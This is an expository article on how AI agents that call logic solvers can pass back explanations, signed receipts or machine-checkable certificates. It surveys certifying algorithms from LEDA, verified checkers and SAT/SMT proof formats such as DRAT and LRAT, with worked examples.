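# Machine-checkable certificates and narrated explanations when AI agents delegate to tools

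## Delegation to tools, and the three things an agent can pass back

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with other software. It reads a request, calls a tool such as a search service, a Python interpreter or a constraint solver, reads the output, and continues until it has an answer for the user. Handing part of a problem to a tool is called delegation. Agents delegate because some tools are reliable at tasks where language models are not, such as exact logical reasoning.

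The user normally sees only the agent's final message, and so learns what the tool computed second-hand. Along with the answer, the agent can pass back an explanation in words, a signed record of the tool call, or a certificate. A certificate is data that a small program called a checker can use to confirm that the answer is correct for that input. These three support quite different conclusions, as a very small example shows.

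### Two features and four rules

A user is configuring a product with two optional features, x and y, and asks whether any setting obeys four rules: at least one feature is on, y needs x, x needs y, and the two are never on together.

The agent rewrites each rule as a clause, which is a list of conditions with "or" between them. A clause holds when at least one of its conditions holds. With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the rules become:

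- x ∨ y (at least one is on)
- x ∨ ¬y (y needs x)
- ¬x ∨ y (x needs y)
- ¬x ∨ ¬y (never both)

The rule "y needs x" becomes x ∨ ¬y because it is broken only when y is on and x is off. The agent then sends the clauses to a solver, a program that decides whether some choice of on and off makes every clause hold at once. The solver returns its formal answer, or verdict, which here is "unsatisfiable". A person can confirm this by hand by checking the four settings: both features off breaks x ∨ y, x alone breaks ¬x ∨ y, y alone breaks x ∨ ¬y, and both on breaks ¬x ∨ ¬y.

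Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, describe the route from a question to an answer as a chain of steps. Applied to the two features, it looks like this:

| Step | Who performs it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | the user | asks in English whether any setting obeys the rules |
| Formalization | the language model | writes the four clauses |
| Solving | the solver | returns "unsatisfiable", with a certificate if it can write one |
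| Check | the checker | reads clauses, verdict and certificate, then accepts or rejects |
| Narration | the language model | writes "No, these rules cannot all hold" |

The language model writes the clauses at the start of the chain and the closing sentence at the end, and ordinary programs run in between. Because the language model samples its output, either may differ if the same request is run again. In Huang and Deng's model, the final answer is right if the language model's formula has the same verdict as the formula the user had in mind, the verdict is correct for the formula, and the conclusion in the closing sentence matches the verdict. A certificate bears only on the second condition. Suppose the language model omits "never both" when it writes the clauses. The solver correctly returns "satisfiable" with both features on, the checker correctly accepts, and the user gets a configuration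 that breaks their own rule.

Narration also hides the small step of interpreting the tool's verdict. For the two features, "unsatisfiable" means no, there is no such setting. Engineers who verify software usually write a formula that describes a violation, as Huang and Deng do, and then "unsatisfiable" means yes, the property holds. The verdict alone doesn't show which meaning applies, so whoever writes the last sentence of the narration has to know how the formula was constructed.

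### An explanation, a receipt, a certificate

An explanation for the two features might read: "No setting works. Each feature needs the other, so they are both on or both off. Both off breaks your rule that at least one must be on, and both on breaks your rule against having both." If the argument is sound, it answers the question the user asked, because it uses the rules in English, not the solver's clauses. It also shows the user a way out, which is to drop the rule against having both and switch both features on. It is not evidence that a solver ran. Readers can be assured of the conclusion only by following the argument, which is easy with four rules and hopeless with forty thousand.

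The software that runs the tools produces the signed record, or receipt, and signs it with a key the model cannot access, as Basu (2026) proposes in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. A sound receipt establishes that this solver received these four clauses at this time and returned "unsatisfiable". It does not establish that the verdict is correct, since a solver with a bug would get an equally genuine receipt for a wrong verdict.

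A certificate for the example is a proof that the clauses contradict one another. Philipp (2026) shows in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, a paper on AI agents that build proof checkers, that two steps are enough. If a sound checker accepts the proof, no setting of x and y makes all four clauses hold, even if the solver is full of bugs or the agent invented the tool call and wrote the proof itself. However, the checker cannot determine whether those clauses match the user's rules.

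### Why some verdicts leave nothing to inspect

Without the rule "never both", the solver returns "satisfiable" and the assignment x on, y on. Anyone can put those values into the three remaining clauses and see that each one holds. The effort of checking grows only in proportion to the length of the formula, and it doesn't matter how the solver found the assignment, even if it was a lucky guess.

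The solver returns only the word "unsatisfiable", which means that no possible setting of the features works. Each additional feature doubles the number of settings. Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, test their method on formulas with up to 250 variables, and 2 to the power 250 has 76 digits. Solvers can handle such formulas, and far larger ones, because they reason about whole groups of settings instead of trying them one at a time. They don't output that reasoning unless someone has built them to write out the steps.

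Even then the record may be very long. Czerner and colleagues point out that a refutation can be exponentially larger than the formula it refutes. Every unsatisfiable formula would have a short, quickly checkable certificate only if NP equals coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have such certificates, and coNP is the same for "no" answers. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal. So the difference between the verdicts seems to come from the problem itself, and better-engineered solvers would not remove it, though we can infer little from this about how long the proofs for any particular formula will be.

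"Optimal" is a mixed case. In a session reproduced in the tutorial *Neurosymbolic AI* (Szeider 2026), a user gives an agent a table of distances and asks for the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals, starting in Vienna. The agent writes a model, calls a solver and gets back a tour, its length of 1564 and a flag reading "optimal: True". It then writes "Shortest route", lists the towns and gives the total in kilometres. The user can check by hand that the tour visits each capital once and that the nine distances add up to 1564. "Shortest" is harder to check because it means that no tour of 1563 kilometres or less exists, which is equivalent to an "unsatisfiable" verdict. That claim covers all 40,320 orders in which to visit the other eight capitals, and the flag is the only support for it.

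These awkward verdicts are often the ones people want. Philipp observes that many security analyses state their strongest results as negatives, such as no attack on the protocol or no timing leak in the hardware. A wrong "unsatisfiable" there gives false assurance. Philipp found four solvers that produced wrong "unsatisfiable" verdicts, including Z3, a Microsoft solver that many of the systems described below rely on. Z3 is an SMT solver, which means its formulas can contain arithmetic and other theories as well as on/off variables, while a SAT solver handles only on/off variables. A wrong "satisfiable" does much less damage because the bad assignment fails as soon as somebody tries it.

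To test whether a claim follows from some premises, one adds the claim's negation to the premises and checks whether the result is satisfiable. If it is not, the claim follows, so a "yes" here also rests on an "unsatisfiable" result, which gives the user nothing to try out. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen et al., 2026) also requires that the premises be satisfiable on their own. Without that requirement, the four feature rules would entail anything, because they contradict each other.

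### How language models came to use solvers

Researchers began joining language models to solvers in earnest in 2023, when models wrote fluent chains of reasoning that often contained logical mistakes. To address this, researchers had the model translate the problem into the solver's input language and left the reasoning to the solver. Three systems from that year established this approach, and all three return an answer without a proof.

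*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) splits the work among a language model that formulates the problem, a symbolic solver and a result interpreter. The interpreter, which is either a set of fixed rules or another call to a model, turns output such as "convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3" into "the convertible is the oldest". With GPT-3.5, the system improved on the model's direct answers by an average of 39.2 percent across five sets of logic problems, and on its step-by-step reasoning by 18.4 percent. Pan and colleagues call the reasoning faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

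Logic-LM returns a label or the letter of a multiple-choice option, which does not show whether a solver produced the answer. When a formula does not run, Logic-LM falls back on the language model's own reasoning in words. On puzzles from the American law-school admission test, only 32.6 percent of GPT-4's formulas ran, or 39.8 percent after the model had used error messages to repair them, so most of the answers to those questions did not come from a solver.

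*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had the model write down a problem's constraints and left both the planning and the calculation to Z3. On arithmetic problems that require systems of equations, accuracy rose to 69.4 percent, from 46.5 percent for step-by-step reasoning. The user receives the computed value. Ye and colleagues note that every solver they considered could also produce a proof that the answer follows from the constraints. These proofs could have provided the material for a certificate, but the researchers didn't need them because they were measuring accuracy.

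SatLM also treats "unsatisfiable" as a sign of a possible translation error. An exam problem presumably has an answer, so contradictory constraints suggest that the model mistranslated something, and the system can decline to answer. This policy is sensible for word problems but suits configuration questions less well, because "unsatisfiable" can be the correct answer, as it is for the user with two features.

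In LINC, by Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), the model translates premises and a conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language with "for all" and "there exists", and a theorem prover called Prover9 returns True, False or Uncertain. The system samples ten translations and takes a majority vote. GPT-4 scored 98.3 percent this way on a synthetic test called ProofWriter. The vote can combine results from up to ten different formalizations, so a user who wanted a proof would first have to ask which formula it should prove. In one reported error, the premises were that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*, but the translation never stated that Harry is a person. Prover9 returned Uncertain, which was correct for the formulas it was given.

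Huang and Deng note that all three systems were evaluated on whether their final answers were right, on the assumption that the last step reports the verdict correctly. That assumption is safe when a fixed rule maps "entailment" to "True", but less safe when a model writes free text around the result, which is how people now mostly encounter solvers.

The change came with tool calling, in which a model outputs a structured request to run a named function and then reads the result. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such requests that lets a developer wrap a tool once for use in any compatible application. *Bridging Language Models and Symbolic Solvers via the Model Context Protocol* (Szeider, 2025) describes MCP Solver, the software behind the Austrian tour, which uses the protocol to connect language models to four kinds of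 solver. The agent encodes the problem one item at a time. The server checks each new item, mainly for syntax errors, and returns a precise message if it finds an error. When the encoding is complete, the agent calls the solver, reviews the result and reports to the user in ordinary prose.

For the SAT solvers, the server returns the satisfiability status, the values of the variables and, for optimization, the objective value, but no proof. Instead, Szeider added a second agent as reviewer, which by default runs on the same language model as the first and sees only the problem, the encoding and the solution. For a satisfiable problem, the reviewer examines whether the solution fits. For an unsatisfiable one, it has no solution to examine, so it considers whether the encoding contains all the constraints of the original problem and no spurious ones. This check is useful, and a certificate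 would not cover it, but it still requires trusting the solver's verdict.

Szeider ran twenty problems five times each and found all hundred results correct by manual inspection. This is good evidence that the arrangement works, but weak evidence about harder cases, because the problems were small or medium-sized. On the four problems that Szeider made unsatisfiable, the agent called the solver an average of 3.4 times per run, compared with 1.7 on the other sixteen. A university timetable took one call per run in its solvable version and 4.2 in its unsolvable version, which also used four times as many tokens. Szeider does not discuss the difference, and with only four unsatisfiable problems it could be chance. But we would expect it if the agent gets back only "unsatisfiable" and has to edit its encoding and solve again to tell a real contradiction from its own mistake.

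By 2026 researchers were training models to use solvers instead of only prompting them to. *SAT-RL* (2026) trains language models for logical reasoning with a collection of Python packages that includes Z3, SAT solvers and Google's optimization library OR-Tools. Ganguly and colleagues trained models with 4 to 27 billion parameters to write complete programs for Z3, read the verdicts, repair the programs and then commit to an answer. Across 37 benchmarks their smallest model went from 85.6 to 97.0 percent correct per attempt, while making fewer solver calls. Behind each answer is a program that a user could read and run again, a real advance on 2023 for anyone who wants to see what the model sent to the solver. But when the verdict is "unsatisfiable", a user who reruns the program still has to trust that Z3 is correct.

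## The case for certificates: programs that prove each answer

Users of algorithm libraries had to take answers on trust long before language models called solvers. In 1991 Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher added a planarity test to LEDA, their C++ library of graph and geometry algorithms. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. It is planar if someone can draw it on paper with no edges crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that LEDA had declared non-planar, together with a drawing of it without crossings. The algorithm was well known and correct, but the code contained a mistake that took Mehlhorn and Näher some days to find.

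LEDA's planarity test already backed the answer "planar" with a description of a drawing, but it gave no evidence for "non-planar", which users accepted partly because they knew the algorithm was sound. As McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues recount in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should back every answer with a proof that its user can easily check. An algorithm that does this is called a certifying algorithm, and the survey's thesis is that only certifying algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks.

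The argument for certificates is based on the limits of the alternatives. A proof that an algorithm is correct does not rule out mistakes in the code that implements it. Testing requires inputs whose correct answers are already known. Formal verification, a computer-checked proof that the code is correct on every input, was not feasible for complex programs in languages like C++. A certificate proves only that one particular answer is correct, so nobody has to prove that the whole program is.

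### What a witness has to do

Write x for the input, y for the answer and w for the witness, which is another name for the certificate. The precondition φ(x) states what a legitimate input looks like, and the postcondition ψ(x, y) states what makes y a correct answer to x. The witness predicate W(x, y, w) is the test that the checker carries out. It must have the following property, with ∧ for "and" and → for "implies":

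φ(x) ∧ W(x, y, w) → ψ(x, y)

If the input is legitimate and the test succeeds, the answer is correct, no matter who or what produced y and w.

McConnell and colleagues add two informal requirements. The test must be trivial to carry out, and the implication must have a simple proof, so that users can see why w shows that y is correct. Dropping either requirement would allow useless witnesses. If w is a complete trace of the program's run, a checker can replay it easily, but concluding that y is correct would require proving the whole program correct. If W is just the postcondition, the implication is trivial, but the checker has to solve the original problem.

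Users do not need to know why a witness always exists or how the program finds it. The programmer has to understand this, and it is often the hard part of the mathematics.

### Common divisors and two-colourings

Take the greatest common divisor of 391 and 299. Euclid's algorithm divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders: 391 = 1 · 299 + 92, then 299 = 3 · 92 + 23, then 92 = 4 · 23 with nothing left over. The answer is 23, and the plain algorithm returns only that. The extended version also works back through the divisions to express 23 in terms of the inputs:

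23 = 299 − 3 · 92 = 299 − 3 · (391 − 299) = 4 · 299 − 3 · 391

The witness is the pair of coefficients, −3 and 4. The checker confirms that 23 divides both inputs (391 = 17 · 23 and 299 = 13 · 23) and that 4 · 299 − 3 · 391 = 1196 − 1173 = 23. This is enough because any number that divides both inputs also divides 4 · 299 − 3 · 391, so no common divisor is larger than 23.

Suppose a bug makes the program answer 1. The division test passes, because 1 is a common divisor. But the program must also supply whole numbers p and q with 391p + 299q = 1. None exist, because the left side is always a multiple of 23, so neither a bug nor a malicious programmer can produce a witness for the wrong answer.

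The next example is the yes-or-no question of whether a graph is bipartite, which means that one can colour its vertices red and green so that every edge joins a red vertex to a green one. The witness for "yes" is such a colouring, and the witness for "no" is a cycle with an odd number of edges. Colours have to alternate around a cycle, so on an odd one the starting vertex would need both colours.

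The usual algorithm can produce both witnesses with a small change: it also records which vertex each colour came from. Take vertices A to E with edges AB, AC, BD, CE and DE. The program colours A red and its neighbours B and C green, then colours D red from B and E red from C. When it checks the edges, it finds that DE joins two red vertices. It then uses its records to trace D back through B to A, and E back through C to A. Vertices of the same colour are either both an even or both an odd number of steps from the start, so the two routes plus the edge joining them always have an odd total length. If the routes share a stretch near the start, the program drops it from both. In this example, the result is the five-edge cycle A–B–D–E–C–A. The checker only has to confirm that these edges are in the graph, form a closed loop and are odd in number.

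Both answers have short witnesses here, which is more than anyone can promise for satisfiability.

### Planar graphs

To show that a graph is planar, LEDA supplies lists as the witness rather than a drawing, because it is not easy to check quickly that a drawing has no crossings. Each vertex has a list of its edges in anticlockwise order. The checker uses these lists to trace the boundaries of the regions. It follows an edge to a vertex, takes the next edge in that vertex's list, and continues until it returns to its starting point. In a connected graph with n vertices, m edges and f boundaries, the lists describe a planar drawing exactly when n + f = m + 2, which is Euler's formula. For example, four vertices all joined to one another have six edges. Correct lists give four boundaries, and 4 + 4 = 6 + 2. Lists that fit no planar drawing give only two boundaries, so the checker rejects them.

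Kuratowski published a proof in 1930 that every non-planar graph contains one of two patterns: K5, which is five vertices all joined to one another, or K3,3, which is two groups of three vertices with every vertex joined to all those in the other group. An edge of the pattern may appear in the graph as a longer path. The program outputs the pattern as the witness, and the checker confirms that the paths exist and meet only at their ends.

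Users only need to understand why a planar graph can't contain these patterns, and Euler's formula is enough to show this. K5 has 5 vertices and 10 edges, so a planar drawing of it would have 7 regions. But each region touches at least 3 edges and each edge touches at most 2 regions, so there can be at most 6 regions (20/3, rounded down). K3,3 has 6 vertices and 9 edges, so a planar drawing of it would have 5 regions. Its cycles all have at least 4 edges, so there can be at most 4 regions (18/4, rounded down). The check doesn't rely on the harder half of Kuratowski's theorem, which says that every non-planar graph contains one of these patterns.

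Finding the pattern was more work. In 1994 Mehlhorn and Näher used a simple method that deletes edges one at a time, keeping the graph non-planar, until only the pattern is left. It took quadratic time, so a graph twice as large took about four times as long. They later found a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

### Witnesses that an answer is the best possible

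Linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, supplies witnesses for a family of problems. Suppose a workshop earns 30 on a table and 20 on a stool. A table takes two units of wood, a stool takes one, and each piece takes an hour of work. The workshop has 100 units of wood and 80 hours. For t tables and s stools, the task is to maximize 30t + 20s subject to 2t + s ≤ 100 and t + s ≤ 80. A solver returns 20 tables and 60 stools, which earn 1800. Substituting these numbers into the constraints shows that the plan is feasible. The witness that no plan earns more is a pair of multipliers, 10 for each constraint, because multiplying both constraints by 10 and adding them gives 30t + 20s ≤ 1800.

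In general the task is to maximize cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where x is the plan, c lists the earnings, A the resources each product uses and b the limits. The multipliers y must not be negative, and they must satisfy yᵀA ≥ cᵀ, so that the combined constraint values each product at no less than it earns. Then every feasible plan satisfies

cᵀx ≤ yᵀAx ≤ yᵀb

Finding the lowest bound yᵀb is also a linear program, called the dual. When a plan and a set of multipliers reach the same value, both are optimal. If both programs have feasible solutions, such a pair always exists. This is the difficult theorem in the field, and again the checker does not rely on it. Most of LEDA's checkers for network and matching problems use duality.

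Solvers for linear programs usually calculate with rounded numbers, so the two values rarely agree exactly. One remedy in the survey is to keep only the solver's choice of which constraints and variables determine the optimum, then recompute both solutions in exact fractions. Users have good reason to check answers, since version 4.2 of the mathematics package Mathematica returned 2 as the optimum when minimizing x subject to x = 1 and x = 2. Substituting 2 into the constraints exposes the mistake. The correct answer, that there is no solution, also has a witness, because subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0 = 1.

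If the answer must be in whole numbers, the best multipliers may leave a gap between the plan and the bound. Solvers then split the problem into cases and prove a bound for each. McConnell and colleagues cite a tour through 85,900 cities that other researchers certified as optimal this way. The "optimal: True" for Austria's nine capitals is the same kind of claim, but without a certificate.

### When the input is not legitimate

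The witness property guarantees nothing if the precondition fails. Binary search looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. Its witness that a number is absent is a pair of neighbouring entries, one smaller than the number and one larger. If it searches for 4 in the list 2, 9, 4, 11, it compares 4 with 9, then with 2, and answers "absent" with the witness 2 < 4 < 9. The checker correctly accepts this witness, but the answer is wrong because the list isn't sorted. The checker could read the whole list to confirm that it is sorted, but that would lose the speed that makes binary search worthwhile.

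McConnell and colleagues grade algorithms by how they deal with this:

- A strongly certifying algorithm halts on every input and proves either that its answer is correct or that the input is illegitimate, so the user knows which. One of their examples takes any graph and either colours it with five colours, so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, or proves that it is not planar.
- A certifying algorithm also halts on every input, but its witness may leave open whether the answer is correct or the input illegitimate. Binary search belongs here.
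- A weakly certifying algorithm may run forever on an illegitimate input. A program that tries random settings of a formula until one works is of this kind, if the precondition is that the formula is satisfiable. Given the four rules for the two product features, it would never stop.

Where every input is legitimate, the three grades coincide.

### What LEDA's users and developers gained

In a 2014 talk, also called *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn says that LEDA adopted the principle in 1995 and that the library was rewritten over the next four years. Mehlhorn claims to have been the first, with Näher, to build a large library on certifying algorithms, but not to have invented them. By 2010 LEDA had checkers for all its network and matching algorithms, for planarity and for basic geometry, though large parts of the library still had none.

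The checkers are short. LEDA's planarity module has 900 lines of code and its checkers have 130. For maximum matchings, the figures are 280 and 26. A user has to trust only the checker and the argument behind it, so the main program can run on an untrusted server, or its owner can keep the code secret. Tampering does no harm, since an altered answer that passes the check is correct. A rejected answer may still be correct, because the error may be only in the witness.

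For developers, every run became a test, even when nobody knew the right answer, and checkers caught errors in the module that made them. Writing a checker also forced the developers to state each problem exactly, which revealed that one routine silently assumed its graph had no isolated vertices. McConnell and colleagues say that checkers greatly increased LEDA's reliability. They are judging their own library and offer examples like these instead of error counts from before and after, but the examples are concrete and make it easy to see how checkers could improve reliability.

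A checker can still test too little. A sorting program that returned "1, 2, 3" for every input would pass a check of the order alone. The checker must also compare the output with a copy of the input that the program cannot change.

The main forerunner is the theory of program checking, which Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan began in 1989. Their checker calls the program again, on other inputs if necessary, and rejects a wrong answer with high probability. It uses no witness, so it suits existing programs that return only an answer. A later extension also corrects errors. If an adding routine is right for most inputs, one can add x and y by picking a random r and adding x + r to y − r. McConnell and colleagues object that Blum and Kannan allow the checker to be complex yet assume it is correct.

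### Verifying the checkers

The same objection applies, more weakly, to LEDA. Until 2011, Mehlhorn's answer to "who checks the checker?" was that checkers are very simple. In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013), Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues replaced that answer with proofs for three of LEDA's checkers, which cover connectivity, shortest paths and maximum matchings. For each, they proved that the checker always halts and accepts exactly when W holds, and that W has the witness property. They verified C versions of the checkers with an automatic tool called VCC and proved the mathematics in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small kernel checks every step. They did not verify the algorithms themselves, so LEDA may still fail to find a witness, but a verified checker cannot accept a wrong answer.

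The proofs exposed a bug in the matching checker. A matching is a set of edges no two of which share a vertex, and the task is to find one with as many edges as possible. The witness labels the vertices with numbers so that every edge either touches a vertex labelled 1 or joins two vertices with the same label of 2 or more. A matching has at most one edge for each vertex labelled 1 and, for each higher label, at most half as many edges as there are vertices with that label. If nᵢ vertices have label i, a matching therefore has at most n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + … edges, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and one that reaches this bound is as large as possible.

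LEDA's checker never tested whether the edges in the answer were in the graph. In a graph with only the edges AB and BC, labeling B with 1 and the other vertices with 0 limits a matching to one edge. A checker with this gap would accept AC as the answer, even though that edge does not exist. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes the gap slightly differently, as a missing test of whether the answer is a matching. Either way, experts had published a 26-line program that was missing a necessary test, which is a strong argument for verifying even simple checkers.

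VCC sends its proof obligations to Z3, the solver in which Philipp later found wrong "unsatisfiable" verdicts. Users therefore also had to trust a large, unverified program, though this doesn't mean that the LEDA proofs are wrong. Noschinski, Rizkallah and Mehlhorn (2014), in *Verification of Certifying Computations through AutoCorres and Simpl*, moved the whole proof into Isabelle. Rizkallah, in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, then redid the shortest-path checker that way in about 450 lines of program and proof, and judged the effort comparable to the earlier method's or smaller. That checker is written in Simpl, a programming language defined inside Isabelle, and the C version was still to come.

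### Limits of the idea

McConnell and colleagues proved that any deterministic program that accepts all inputs and has a formal proof of correctness can be made certifying with at most a constant-factor slowdown. They had set out to prove that some algorithms cannot be certifying without becoming much slower. In their construction, the witness consists of the program's text, the correctness proof and a trace of the run, and the checker verifies the proof and replays the trace. For programs with a precondition, the same construction gives a weakly certifying version, but a certifying one does not always exist. For example, no certifying algorithm exists for running a given program on a given input under the precondition that the program halts on that input, because such an algorithm would have to solve the halting problem.

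McConnell and colleagues acknowledge that the construction has little practical use, because people want certificates precisely when they have no correctness proof. In the 2014 talk, Mehlhorn still believed that "the opposite should be true", but he could prove the theorem for every formal definition tried so far. Some colleagues wanted to limit the witness to a length polynomial in the length of the input, but then only problems in both NP and coNP could have certifying algorithms. McConnell and colleagues rejected the limit because long witnesses had already proved useful for harder problems. They count a refutation of an unsatisfiable formula as a witness even when it is exponentially long. Whether an algorithm counts as certifying therefore remains, in their words, "a matter of taste".

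Good witnesses can also take decades to find. A graph is 3-connected if removing any two vertices leaves it in one piece. A program can easily certify a "no" by naming two vertices whose removal breaks the graph apart. Linear-time tests had existed since 1973, but in 2010 the best certifying algorithm still took quadratic time, and the survey listed finding a faster one as an open problem. Schmidt's *Certifying 3-Connectivity in Linear Time* presents one that runs in linear time. Its witness for a "yes" is a sequence of steps that builds the graph up from a small one, with each step preserving 3-connectivity. For data structures that answer a stream of requests, some checking work is unavoidable. A priority queue, for example, returns the smallest item stored in it. A checker that must catch every wrong item immediately needs about as many comparisons as sorting the items, but far fewer if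 it may report errors later.

Randomized algorithms are hard to certify for a different reason. A Monte Carlo algorithm always finishes quickly but is sometimes wrong, say one time in four. If it also produced witnesses that an equally fast checker could verify without randomness, anyone could rerun it until the checker accepted. That would give an algorithm that is never wrong and still fast on average, so finding such witnesses means finding a better algorithm. There is a very fast Monte Carlo algorithm for finding the smallest set of edges whose removal cuts a graph in two, but McConnell and colleagues knew of no certificate for its answers.

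One solution is to allow the checker some chance of error too. Al-Khwarizmi's ninth-century book on algebra contains a partial check for multiplication called casting out nines, which replaces each number by its repeated digit sum. For 23 · 17 = 391, the digit sums of the factors are 5 and 8, whose product 40 reduces to 4, as does 391. But the wrong answer 319 also reduces to 4, so it passes. Checks that choose at random what to test do better. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed checking whether the product of two matrices A and B is C by picking a random vector x of zeros and ones and comparing A(Bx) with Cx, which is much faster than multiplying the matrices again. A wrong C passes each round with probability at most one half, so its chance of passing twenty independent rounds is below one in a million.

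## How solvers write proofs that a small checker can verify

Unsatisfiable formulas have no known equivalent of the odd cycle, so a solver has to write out its reasoning. Developers call this proof logging.

A SAT solver searches by guessing values and working out what follows. When the guesses lead to a contradiction, it records a new clause that rules out the combination responsible, and continues with this learned clause as an extra rule. It answers "unsatisfiable" when the clauses lead to a contradiction without any guesses. The learned clauses, listed in order, are therefore nearly a proof. The reader only needs a way to confirm, with little computation, that each clause follows from the ones before it.

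### Reverse unit propagation

The usual test is reverse unit propagation, or RUP. If every condition in a clause but one is false, the last one must hold. Unit propagation means applying this rule repeatedly. To test a new clause, the checker assumes that all its conditions are false and propagates. If propagation makes every condition in an existing clause false, the assumption was impossible, so the new clause follows.

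The two product features have the clauses (1) x ∨ y, (2) x ∨ ¬y, (3) ¬x ∨ y and (4) ¬x ∨ ¬y. Philipp refutes them by adding two clauses, each with a list of clause numbers called hints:

- Step 5 adds the clause x, with hints 1, 2. The checker assumes that x is off. Clause 1 then forces y on. In clause 2, x is false and ¬y is false, so nothing in the clause holds. Therefore x cannot be off, and the checker adds the clause x.
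- Step 6 adds the empty clause, with hints 5, 3, 4. The empty clause has no conditions, so there is nothing to assume. Clause 5 forces x on. In clause 3, ¬x is now false, so y must be on. In clause 4, ¬x and ¬y are both false, which is a contradiction.

No setting can satisfy a clause without conditions, so a proof that reaches the empty clause has refuted the formula.

Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, describes the text format for such proofs. With 1 for x, 2 for y and a minus sign for "not", the whole certificate is two lines:

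```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Each line gives the new clause's number, its conditions, a zero, the hints and a final zero.

The checker would reject a proof that went straight to the empty clause, because each of the four original clauses has two open conditions and propagation never starts. The solver has to try out cases, since RUP does not. When the solver tries x off and fails, it records the result as the clause x.

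### DRAT, LRAT and the use of hints

DRAT, a format from 2014 that became standard in SAT solving, lists the new clauses without hints and lets the solver delete clauses it no longer needs. Deleting a clause removes a rule, so it can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. It also saves the checker a lot of work. Szeider measured two large certificates and found that the clauses in force at any one time were at most 2.1 percent of all the clauses added in one, and 0.2 percent in the other.

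The "RAT" in DRAT stands for resolution asymmetric tautology, a step that can add a clause that does not follow from the others. For example, if a formula's only clause is x ∨ y, the clause x does not follow, because the formula is also satisfied when only y is true. But no clause contains ¬x, so setting x to true in any satisfying assignment keeps the formula satisfied. Adding x is therefore safe if the only question is whether the formula can be satisfied.

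In general, the checker picks one condition x of the new clause and finds every existing clause that contains ¬x. It combines the rest of each such clause with the new clause and tests the result by RUP. If all the tests succeed, then any assignment that satisfies the existing clauses but not the new one can be changed to satisfy them all by making x true. Solvers use RAT steps to define new variables and to skip symmetric cases. RUP steps, RAT steps and deletions all preserve satisfiability, so a proof that starts from a satisfiable formula cannot reach the empty clause.

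After each assumption, a DRAT checker has to search for a clause that propagates, meaning one with a single open condition, possibly among millions. It has to search again after every value it sets. Doing this quickly takes elaborate code, which a checker should avoid. LRAT removes the search by numbering the clauses and adding hints that list which ones to use, in order. In step 5, the checker goes to clause 1, confirms that only one condition is open, sets it, and goes to clause 2. The checker doesn't have to trust the hints, because a hint that names the wrong clause only makes the step fail.

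A program that nobody needs to trust still does the search. The solver CaDiCaL writes the hints itself, since it tracks which clauses it uses. For solvers that write only DRAT, a converter finds the hints afterwards. Converters can also trim a proof by dropping the steps that the empty clause does not depend on. *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning* (Bjørner, Heule and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Dagstuhl seminar for proof-logging researchers, where Heule said that trimming was the key to proof logging's success in SAT.

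### Arithmetic, "for all" and simplification

An SMT formula can contain the statements x > 0 and x < 0. The SAT solver inside an SMT solver treats them as unrelated true/false variables and may set both to true. A separate arithmetic component then supplies the clause ¬(x > 0) ∨ ¬(x < 0), which always holds in arithmetic. The SAT solver adds this clause, called a theory lemma, and continues. The resulting clausal proof includes some clauses that came from arithmetic or another theory. RUP cannot confirm those clauses, so they need separate evidence.

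For linear inequalities, the evidence is a list of multipliers, like those that showed the workshop's plan to be optimal. *An Extensible Ad Hoc Interface between Lean and Mathematica* (2017) includes this example:

- 2x + 4y ≤ 4
- −x ≤ 1
- −y ≤ −5

Multiplying the inequalities by 1, 2 and 4 and adding them gives 2x + 4y − 2x − 4y ≤ 4 + 2 − 20, which simplifies to 0 ≤ −14. This is false, so no x and y satisfy all three. The multipliers 1, 2 and 4 are a Farkas certificate. For inequalities Av ≤ b, where v lists the unknowns, a Farkas certificate is a list λ of non-negative multipliers with λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. One exists whenever no real numbers satisfy the inequalities.

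In the 2017 system, Mathematica finds the multipliers and the proof assistant Lean checks them. In *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), the solver can calculate with floating-point numbers as long as it exports fractions, which the checker adds up exactly.

Proofs about whole numbers also need a rounding rule. No whole number n satisfies both 2n ≥ 1 and 2n ≤ 1, but n = 1/2 does, so there is no Farkas certificate. With rounding, 2n ≤ 1 implies n ≤ 0, which contradicts 2n ≥ 1. Philipp's certificate format for Z3 has a separate step for such rounding.

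Formulas about programs also contain many "for all" statements. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents an SMT solver for program verification and illustrates it with a loop that computes an upper bound for a list of numbers. The loop reads one entry at a time and raises the bound if the entry exceeds it. To show that the bound is still valid after entry i is read, the verification tool assumes that all entries before i are at most the old bound. The solver then searches for a position up to i whose entry exceeds the new bound. The result "unsatisfiable" means that no such position exists, so the loop keeps the bound valid.

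The solver names the supposed bad position j and applies the "for all" assumption to j. If j comes before i, its entry is at most the old bound, and the new bound is no lower. Otherwise j equals i, and the new bound is at least entry i by construction. The solver had to choose j from infinitely many possible instances, but the checker only has to substitute j into the assumption and confirm that the name appears nowhere else, because a name already in use might carry other constraints.

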